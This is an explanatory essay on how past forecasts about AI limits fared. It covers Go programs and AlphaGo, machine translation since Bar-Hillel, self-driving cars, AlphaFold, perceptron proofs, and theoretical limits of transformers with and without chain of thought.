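In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a grid, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game lasts around 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. The table shows what this does to a search twelve turns deep, assuming perfect alpha-beta pruning and a machine that examines 100 million positions a second:

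| Game | Moves per turn | Positions to examine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 3.7 billion | 37 seconds |
| Go | 250 | 490 trillion | 8 weeks |

Even twelve turns would often be too few in Go, where a stone can decide a fight that takes place fifty turns later.

In Go, scoring positions was probably a bigger obstacle than the number of possible moves. In chess, adding up the pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on) gives a fair idea of who is winning. Go stones are all alike, and most of them stay on the board. Who is winning depends on which groups of stones will survive and which areas they will enclose, and that may depend on a stone on the far side of the board. Programmers tried for decades to write a formula for this and never found a good one. The 9-by-9 version of Go supports this explanation, because programs using chess-style search played it poorly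 even though it has at most 81 moves a turn.

In July 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, suggested "maybe ten years" to Wired, though he said he didn't like making predictions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, also estimated about a decade by extending the recent rate of improvement. A program beat the European champion in 2015 and one of the world's best players in 2016.

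The most accurate of the well-known forecasts came from Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips. Hsu argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years, using the kind of intensive search Deep Blue had used. He was right about the date, but the program that succeeded used a different method. Hut had good reasons to think chess-style search would fail, but his forecast was about eighty years too long.

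### Playing games to the end

Progress after 2006 came from a way of searching that needs no scoring formula. In Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom named, a program estimates how good a position is by playing many quick games from it to the end, choosing moves partly at random. The rules of Go determine who has won each one. Every round has four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions explored so far.
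2. **Expand.** On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. **Simulate.** Play a quick game from there to the end (a "playout").
4. **Update.** Record the win or loss for every move on the path.

The program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used rule for this in 2006. It chooses the move with the highest value of

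win rate + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of playouts so far, n is the number that began with this move, and c sets how much the program explores. Here is an example with 100 playouts and c = 1:

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, because ten playouts are weak evidence. If C keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to the others. Over thousands of rounds most of the effort goes into a few good moves, so the tree grows deep there and stays shallow elsewhere.

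Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the 9-by-9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. On the full board, MoGo beat a professional in 2008 with a handicap of nine extra stones placed at the start. By 2013 Crazy Stone could beat a professional with a handicap of four. This was a large improvement, but four stones is still a wide gap, and partly random playouts often gave wrong evaluations of fights in which only one precise sequence of moves works.

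### What the networks added

Silver, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind closed the gap between Go programs and professional players with AlphaGo, which they described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They kept the tree search that earlier programs used and trained neural networks to guide it.

DeepMind began with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move. Its researchers trained the network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. The network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The researchers then improved a copy through reinforcement learning by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 playouts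 for each move.

Next they trained a value network to estimate the chance of winning from a position, which nobody had managed to do with a formula. They trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. When they had used many positions from the same game, the network memorised results, because neighbouring positions look almost identical and have the same winner.

During a game, the policy network directs the search towards likely moves. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout. Silver and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, all on a single machine, and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76% and one rated 400 points higher about 91%:

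| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with playouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Search with both networks, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Search with both networks and playouts | 2,890 |

AlphaGo's search without its networks and its policy network without search were about equally strong, and both were more than 1,300 Elo points below the full program. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four to one in March 2016. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, by three to nil.

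AlphaGo had still learned from human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed them in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Their AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and a single network with random weights, which produced both the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. It improved through a loop:

1. Before each move in a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 rounds of tree search guided by the network.
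2. The search changes the network's first guesses. A move that looked good but leads to trouble gets fewer visits, so the visit counts are a better guide than the original probabilities.
3. Training adjusts the network to match the visit counts and to predict who won the game.
4. The better network then guides the next searches, which produce better training data.

AlphaGo Zero no longer needed playouts. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but it lost to the self-taught one.

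Learning made search work in Go but did not replace it. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network without search was rated 3,055. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

### Judgement in the two games

In 1965 Dreyfus listed chess and Go together as games that call for "global intuition" as well as counting out. He was wrong about chess, since a fast search with a formula written by people was enough to beat the champion. He was much closer to right about Go. In 1972 he wrote that programs needed something like "the master's way of seeing the board as having promising and threatening areas", which fairly describes what DeepMind's policy and value networks provide. He was wrong to expect that this would take a non-digital machine, since the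 networks learned it on digital hardware.

In Go, a different method therefore replaced chess-style search, though success also took more resources. Researchers had trained neural networks to play Go since the 1990s with weak results, and AlphaGo depended on bigger networks, more games and much faster chips. Simon and Munakata had already written in 1997 that pattern recognition would gradually replace speed and that programs should learn the patterns themselves. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

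The learned approach later worked for chess too. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, had taught itself chess and played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. So a chess program can benefit from something like a master's selectivity, even though Deep Blue beat Kasparov without it.

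## How did machines come to do tasks whose rules nobody could write down?

Programmers never found a good formula for judging a Go position, but AlphaGo's networks learned to judge positions from games. People have many other skills that they can't reduce to rules, and critics made this point about translation and driving. Biologists had a related problem with proteins, whose shapes they could rarely calculate from physics. The critics had good evidence against the methods of their day. When they also doubted that machines could do these tasks at all, they usually assumed that a programmer would have to supply the missing knowledge.

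### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, and by 1960 he was the field's best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gives the example of Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator into most other languages has to choose between the two meanings, but the text contains no information about the sizes of pens.

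Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know a lot about the world. Giving the machine a whole book would not help if the book never mentions how big pens are.

He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer pick the right meaning in this sentence, and concluded that fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human's was out of the question for the foreseeable future. He attached the argument to a survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), which goes further and calls such translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

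Colleagues asked him why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on endlessly, so no list could hold everything a person knows. He granted that a machine might infer such facts, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it infer them when a person would. He assumed that somebody has to write down either the facts or a scheme for inferring them.

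Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, described two other ways a machine could resolve ambiguous words. It could use the frequencies of all two-word and three-word sequences, or it could have a "learning" organ. Neither existed then, because nobody had counted the word pairs, which he guessed numbered in the billions in German alone, and learning machines were still rudimentary.

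In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) argued that learning machines of any kind then known or foreseen would not improve translations by much. The best example of such a machine was a checkers program whose inventor had given it the rules and a set of strategies, so it learned only how to rank the strategies. Bar-Hillel attributed children's ability to pick up a grammar from a few hundred thousand utterances to an inborn faculty that had taken evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. He thus stated and defended the assumption that no other method would work, which few critics do. His assessment of the learning machines of 1962 was fair, but it was weak evidence about what later machines could do.

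He was right about hand-written rules. In the same lectures he observed that the better linguists understood a language, the more rules they needed to describe it, at least with the grammars then in use. One of the best programs then available had recently taken twelve minutes to analyse the syntax of a 35-word sentence, and it returned several analyses without selecting one.

### What the ALPAC committee forecast

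The US government's sponsors of machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, whose report (ALPAC, 1966) was more careful than its reputation as a failed forecast suggests. The report defined machine translation as going by algorithm from a source text to a useful target text without human translation or editing, which leaves open how the algorithm works. Nobody had yet translated general scientific text in this way, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it.

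The committee had test results showing that people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed the output of four systems for the same article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Another wrote "cages of different fabrics" where the article meant cells of different tissues, an example of Bar-Hillel's problem, since Russian has one word for both cell and cage and another for both tissue and fabric.

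ALPAC thought sudden success was possible but very unlikely. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the knowledge it required. ALPAC's forecast was good for the next decade or two, although some systems became useful in the 1970s, mainly for narrow material such as Canadian weather bulletins or for rough drafts. But American government funding for machine translation largely stopped for about twenty years after the report, so the forecast is harder to judge because it probably helped to delay the progress it was about.

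### Getting the knowledge from text

Researchers who stayed with rules kept adding linguistic modules. According to a paper in the conference proceedings *Translating and The Computer 36*, the results did not improve significantly, and in the early 1990s the field turned to statistics drawn from very large collections of text.

A group at IBM led this change, using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Its system chose the target sentence with the highest value of

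P(target sentence) × P(source sentence | target sentence)

The first factor is how likely the sentence is in the target language, which a program can estimate from text in that language alone. The second is how likely a translator would be to pair it with the source sentence, which the program estimates from the parallel records. Here is a simplified version for Bar-Hillel's sentence, with invented figures. The French word "parc" can mean a park or a playpen:

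| French phrase | Uses per million phrases | Chance that the noun corresponds to "pen" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dans le stylo (writing pen) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| dans le parc | 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The system picks the writing pen by a narrow margin. Slightly different counts would give the right answer, but only because people write about parks so often. Counts like these resolve many ambiguous words correctly, but they don't capture the fact about sizes that Bar-Hillel had in mind. Statistical systems were therefore useful but still made the kind of mistake he described. They also needed a lot of text. In 2006 Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages. The counts included some 315 million different word pairs, which was close to the table Bar-Hillel had asked for 55 years earlier.

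Neural networks came closer to capturing the fact itself. Google began moving its translation service to them in 2016, and a year later its researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, and tested it mainly on translation. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it with information from the other words, so "toy" and "box" can shift the numbers for "pen" towards the meaning "enclosure". Training on a huge number of sentences determines how large each shift is. In those sentences people put toys in playpens and ink in pens, and a network that picks up such regularities makes better predictions. Nobody had to compile the universal encyclopedia, because people had already written down much of its content while writing about other things.

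Weaver was therefore partly right. The surrounding words are usually enough, as long as the system has already learned from many other texts. Current LLMs translate the toy-box sentence correctly, but it's a poor test because so many textbooks now discuss it.

It is hard to say exactly when Bar-Hillel's forecast failed. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that bilingual judges rated their system's Chinese-to-English news translations as highly as professional ones. Those judges scored one sentence at a time. When Läubli and colleagues showed judges whole documents later that year, the judges preferred the human translations. LLMs have since narrowed that gap. At WMT, the field's annual contest, assessors now often rate the best systems as highly as professional translators on ordinary text between major languages. The organisers subtitled their 2025 results "Time to Stop Evaluating on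 Easy Test Sets". Bar-Hillel's standard was the average output of a qualified translator, and by that standard his forecast held for about sixty years before failing for major languages.

For many other languages, the forecast against high-quality machine translation hasn't failed. There are about 7,000 living languages, and Google's service covers roughly 250. In the 2025 contest, even the best systems did badly at translating into Maasai, which has little written text to learn from. Systems also still struggle with literary style and with keeping names and terms consistent over a long book. The typical error is now the one Bar-Hillel warned about in his 1960 survey, an occasional mistranslation in smooth text that gives readers few clues that anything is wrong. Careful users therefore still have a person check a contract or a medical leaflet.

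### The left turn

Economists later made a similar argument about work. In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) set out to explain which tasks computers would take over from people, and they used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would stay human. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quote the key sentence, which says that because the turn involves so many factors, "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind what a driver does. They take this to mean that driving in traffic can't be automated. The sentence makes a weaker claim, and the book's first chapter says that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do.

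Levy and Murnane did consider learning. Their 2005 paper, *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, sorts tasks into three groups. Some follow rules that a programmer can write, such as issuing a boarding pass. Others follow "inductive" rules, which a statistical model or neural network estimates from past cases. The left turn belongs to a third group, for which nobody could state rules of either kind, "at least today".

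Levy and Murnane's example of an inductive rule suggests why they thought driving was beyond such rules. Mortgage software estimated the risk of default from fourteen items that people had selected from the application form. A driver uses what he sees and hears in the street and what he feels through the brake pedal, and they doubted that anyone could put such information into a form a computer could analyse. They assumed that even when a computer learned its rules, a person had to decide which information it should use. In the 2010s, networks trained directly on camera images removed much of that requirement.

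They illustrated the difficulty with a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell." The economist David Autor, who had worked with them, named it Polanyi's paradox in 2014. People can ride a bicycle or recognise a face without being able to explain how, so they can't program a computer to do it. Autor described two ways round this. Engineers can simplify the machine's surroundings until simple rules are enough, as they do in a factory, or they can let the machine learn from examples. He thought Google's driverless car relied heavily on the first, because it compared its sensor data with detailed maps people had prepared in advance.

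Part of the left turn can be written as a short rule. The car may go if the next oncoming vehicle will take longer to arrive than the car needs to clear the junction, plus a margin. A vehicle 70 metres away at 50 km/h arrives in five seconds. If the turn takes four seconds and the margin is two, the car waits. Human drivers probably don't do this sum, but a car that measures distance with laser sensors can, and it doesn't need to copy a human driver to turn safely. Learning mattered most for the hard part, which is recognising what is in the road and guessing what it will do next, such as whether a cyclist is about to pull out.

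The forecast could be said to have failed on any of several dates. In the 1980s, well before the book appeared, Ernst Dickmanns got a Mercedes van to drive itself for hundreds of miles on highways, according to the Computer History Museum. But in March 2004 the best entry in a desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA covered only about 12 of 230 kilometres. In 2007 DARPA held a race with traffic on the streets of a disused air base. In the qualifying rounds, cars had to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the teams' programs decided when to go largely by hand-written rules. Google announced its self-driving cars in 2010, with staff behind the wheel. Its sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The forecast therefore lasted three years if success on a test course counts as its failure, and sixteen if only a public taxi service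 does.

By the end of 2025 Waymo was providing around 450,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 driverless rides a week, mostly in China. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and about 80% fewer that caused any injury. The data are much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers average roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or one or two over the distance Waymo had covered.

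The remaining failures tend to involve unusual situations. In Austin, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which led to a software recall in December 2025. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped and blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to guide them. The service also runs only in areas that Waymo has mapped and tested, not everywhere a person can drive, so Autor's point about controlled surroundings still partly holds.

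Frey and Osborne made the opposite mistake in 2013, when they saw that machine learning had removed an obstacle and wrote that truck driving would soon be automated. Aurora, an American company, did not begin running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston until 2025, and people still drive nearly all freight trucks.

### Levinthal's count and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Even with a shorter chain and coarser distinctions between shapes, the number is huge. If each of 100 links has just three possible positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A protein that tried ten trillion of them every second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all,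 but many real proteins fold in less than a second.

Levinthal claimed that proteins can't find their shape by random search. He inferred that short stretches of the chain form first and guide the rest. This greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If every link could settle independently, a chain of 100 links with three positions each would need at most 300. Levinthal was right, and he didn't forecast that scientists would never predict protein structures. Later writers often cited his count of possible shapes as the reason prediction was so hard. Their argument also assumes that a computer would have to search through the shapes or follow the folding process, using physics that a programmer had supplied.

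Simulating the folding process is possible but very slow. A simulation calculates the forces between atoms and moves every atom a tiny distance, over and over. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a single millisecond takes 500 billion steps. The company D. E. Shaw Research built a special computer for this, and in 2011 its researchers reported simulating the folding of twelve small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids. Direct calculation was therefore limited mainly by the amount of computing it required, and many proteins are several hundred amino acids long and fold more slowly.

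DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence without simulating how the protein folds. It learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century. It also uses evidence from evolution. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch and have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless the other reverses too. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they are close in space. With enough pairs like this, a network can predict much of the protein's shape.

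DeepMind's researchers built some knowledge into the network, such as the geometry of the chain. But they gave it no formula for the energy of a shape, except in an optional last step that refines the positions of atoms.

The test was CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its main score averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 in 2020 was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest group of proteins. Its typical error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

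That was 51 years after Levinthal's argument, and it refuted only the pessimism that others had drawn from the argument. Learning replaced simulation for this purpose, but it depended on decades of laboratory work that had not yet been done in 1969. A forecaster then who considered learning would still have had to ask where the examples would come from.

AlphaFold 2 predicts less than people sometimes assume. When DeepMind released its predictions for human proteins in 2021, only 58% of the amino acids had confident predictions, partly because many stretches have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually gives one structure even for a protein that works by switching between two. It also predicts the effects of single mutations poorly, often returning nearly the same shape for a mutant that in reality falls apart. It leaves out the small molecules that many proteins bind, which AlphaFold 3 added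 in 2024 along with DNA and RNA. To predict the range of shapes a protein moves through, researchers have partly gone back to physics. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, learned to generate such shapes from a large set of simulations as well as from known structures. AlphaFold also gives the finished shape without showing how the chain folds into it, which was Levinthal's question.

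## What do mathematical proofs about neural networks rule out?

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus argued mostly from what the programs of their day could not do. Critics of neural networks have sometimes had stronger evidence in the form of a mathematical proof. Faster computers can't overturn a proof, but it applies only to the machines and problems defined in it. People have often drawn much broader forecasts from such proofs.

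### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple pictures. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed it in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The perceptron's last stage is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A single threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

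- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. That contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more training or a faster computer would not help.

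XOR is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. The perceptrons in the book also had a first stage of fixed detectors, each connected to a limited part of the picture. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one detector is connected to all n.

They average the perceptron's total over every rearrangement of the inputs. Rearranging the inputs doesn't change parity, so the average must still fall on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on how many inputs are on, and if each detector uses at most k inputs, the average is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. To get parity right for n inputs, the polynomial has to be below the threshold at 0, above it at 1, below it at 2 and so on up to n, so it must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross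 a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

A second layer of adjustable units solves XOR easily. Unit A switches on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, and unit B when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output unit switches on when A − B exceeds 0.5:

| x₁ | x₂ | A (at least one on) | B (both on) | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
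| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same trick works for the parity of n inputs, using n units. The first switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on up to n. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. This doesn't contradict the parity theorem, because each of these units is connected to every input.

Minsky and Papert knew that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943. But nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers. Rosenblatt's learning rule finds suitable weights for a single unit whenever they exist, but it requires the correct output for that unit. Training examples give the correct output only for the whole network, not for the units in the middle.

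Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to more layers would be "sterile", and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. They presented this judgment as a guess, separate from their theorems about networks with fewer layers, which are still true. Many later readers treated the guess and the theorems as a single result.

### What backpropagation added

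A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the output or show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation replaces the jump with a smooth curve and uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error.

Suppose a middle unit feeds the output with a weight of 2, and its curve currently has a slope of 0.25. Raising the unit's input by 0.01 raises its own output by about 0.0025, and the network's output by about 0.005. If the network's answer was too low, the training program increases the weights that push this unit up. It does the same calculation for every weight, working back from the last layer to the first.

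Several people found versions of backpropagation, including Paul Werbos in the 1970s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986, and they trained small networks to solve problems including XOR and parity. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find good weights. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969, and they doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones.

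As the theorems implied, the single-layer perceptron never learned XOR, and a different kind of network replaced it. But the doubts raised in 1969 and 1988 were about multilayer networks, which did work once researchers had a training method and, over the next 25 years, much more data and computing power.

### Transformers that answer at once

More recent proofs concern transformers. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input requires more computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

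Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, many of which involve a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow with the input length n, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

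Many useful tasks are in TC⁰, including counting, parity, sorting, and adding or multiplying long numbers. But some tasks seem to need one step after another. One example is working out which ball ends up in box 1 when five boxes each hold a ball of a different color and someone repeatedly swaps the contents of two boxes.

Clerks can do part of this in parallel. One clerk works out the combined effect of the first two swaps while another does the third and fourth, and so on. Then other clerks combine those results in pairs. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but any fixed number of layers will eventually be too few for this procedure. With four balls or fewer, a mathematical shortcut keeps the number of layers fixed. Most theorists believe there is no such shortcut for five, but nobody had proved it when these papers appeared.

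Several groups have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, if it answers immediately, can solve only problems in TC⁰. They do this by building a circuit that produces the same output as the transformer. The main calculation in each layer is a weighted average of numbers from other positions in the text, which a few layers of gates, including MAJORITY, can compute. Joining these small circuits together still gives a fixed number of layers. The construction works for any weights, so no training data can remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) write in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that it holds "even with ideal parameters".

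The proof allows the transformer's numbers to get slightly more precise as the input gets longer, but real models usually store numbers in 16 or 32 bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with fixed precision the transformer stays inside a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no MAJORITY gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity for inputs of every length, so the transformer can't either, though it is much more powerful than the networks Minsky and Papert studied. Tracking five swapped balls is also provably outside AC⁰. If precision can grow with input length, the claim that the transformer can't track the swaps depends on an unproved conjecture about TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary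 computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

All these limits apply as inputs grow without bound. They imply that each transformer fails at some length, but they don't give the length. If each round of pairing took two layers, a network with 40 layers could in principle handle a million swaps. So these theorems don't explain why a model that answers immediately would lose track after ten swaps.

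### Why a chain of thought lifts the limit

With a chain of thought as working memory, a model can write down an intermediate result and start the next pass through its layers from there. For six swaps, it could write:

| Swap | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green | yellow | white |
| 1 and 2 | blue | red | green | yellow | white |
| 2 and 3 | blue | green | red | yellow | white |
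| 1 and 4 | yellow | green | red | blue | white |
| 3 and 5 | yellow | green | white | blue | red |
| 2 and 4 | yellow | blue | white | green | red |
| 1 and 3 | white | blue | yellow | green | red |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so a network with few layers can easily compute it. A thousand swaps need a thousand rows, but no row is harder than the others. Li and colleagues proved more generally that with T steps of chain of thought, a transformer can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, because it can work out one gate at a time and write down the result.

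The number of steps matters a great deal. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the set of solvable problems grows with it:

| Steps for an input of length n | Steps when n = 1,000 | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Hardly any more |
| About n | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass, including tracking the swaps |
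| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

They could not identify any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Their positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that does the averaging) and a small change to the standard design. They warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Still, a limit that had seemed inherent to transformers turned out to depend on making them answer immediately.

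A transformer can also get more steps without writing text. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, analyse transformers that feed their internal numbers back through the same layers several times before producing any text. Such a model can do many calculations in parallel on each pass, so it could follow 1,000 swaps in about ten passes instead of writing a thousand rows. It would combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. An advantage of chain of thought is that a model can choose its tokens partly at random, which lets it estimate some quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

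Chain of thought is close to a substitute method by the test used earlier for disputed modifications, because the model no longer has to finish its computation within a fixed number of layers.

### Representing a solution and learning it

These results are about whether suitable weights exist. Training can't succeed if none exist, but it may also fail to find weights that do. So a proof that a transformer with chain of thought can solve every problem in a class doesn't mean that any actual model will.

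Training can fail to find a function that a transformer is able to represent. One example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. A transformer whose precision grows slightly with input length can represent parity in a single pass, yet researchers have had trouble training transformers to compute it on long inputs. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed that this is because changing any one bit changes the answer, and a transformer that computes such a function needs very finely tuned weights, which training is unlikely to reach. Multiplication is similar. It is in TC⁰, but LLMs that answered without intermediate steps did badly at it for years.

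Li and colleagues tested learning as well as proving theorems. They trained transformers on four tasks with large amounts of artificial data. One task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is easy to do in parallel. The other three seem to need serial work, including a version of the swapping problem in which the network combines a series of rearrangements. Without a chain of thought, the networks needed many layers for these three tasks or failed. With a chain of thought, they learned all three as long as they had more than a small number of layers. This is good evidence that the theory describes a real difficulty, but the tasks were small and had known correct steps. Someone who wants a model to plan a research project can't supply a large set of correct chains of thought. The proofs also can't show whether reasoning models learned useful steps for harder problems, which has to be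 measured.

### A proof about every learning method

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to rule out much more than one kind of network. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a human. The engineer has perfect data, in the form of pairs of situations and human responses to them, and can use any machine learning method, "present or future". The program only has to choose a possible human response somewhat more often than it would by chance.

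They argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast as the situations become more complex that it soon becomes impossible in practice. They conclude that any AI system created in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". So they try to prove the only-method assumption, at least for methods that learn from examples.

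The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a series of examples with yes-or-no answers, the task is to decide whether some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples and check whether the program it produced did better than guessing. That would quickly solve a problem believed to have no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast learning method can't exist.

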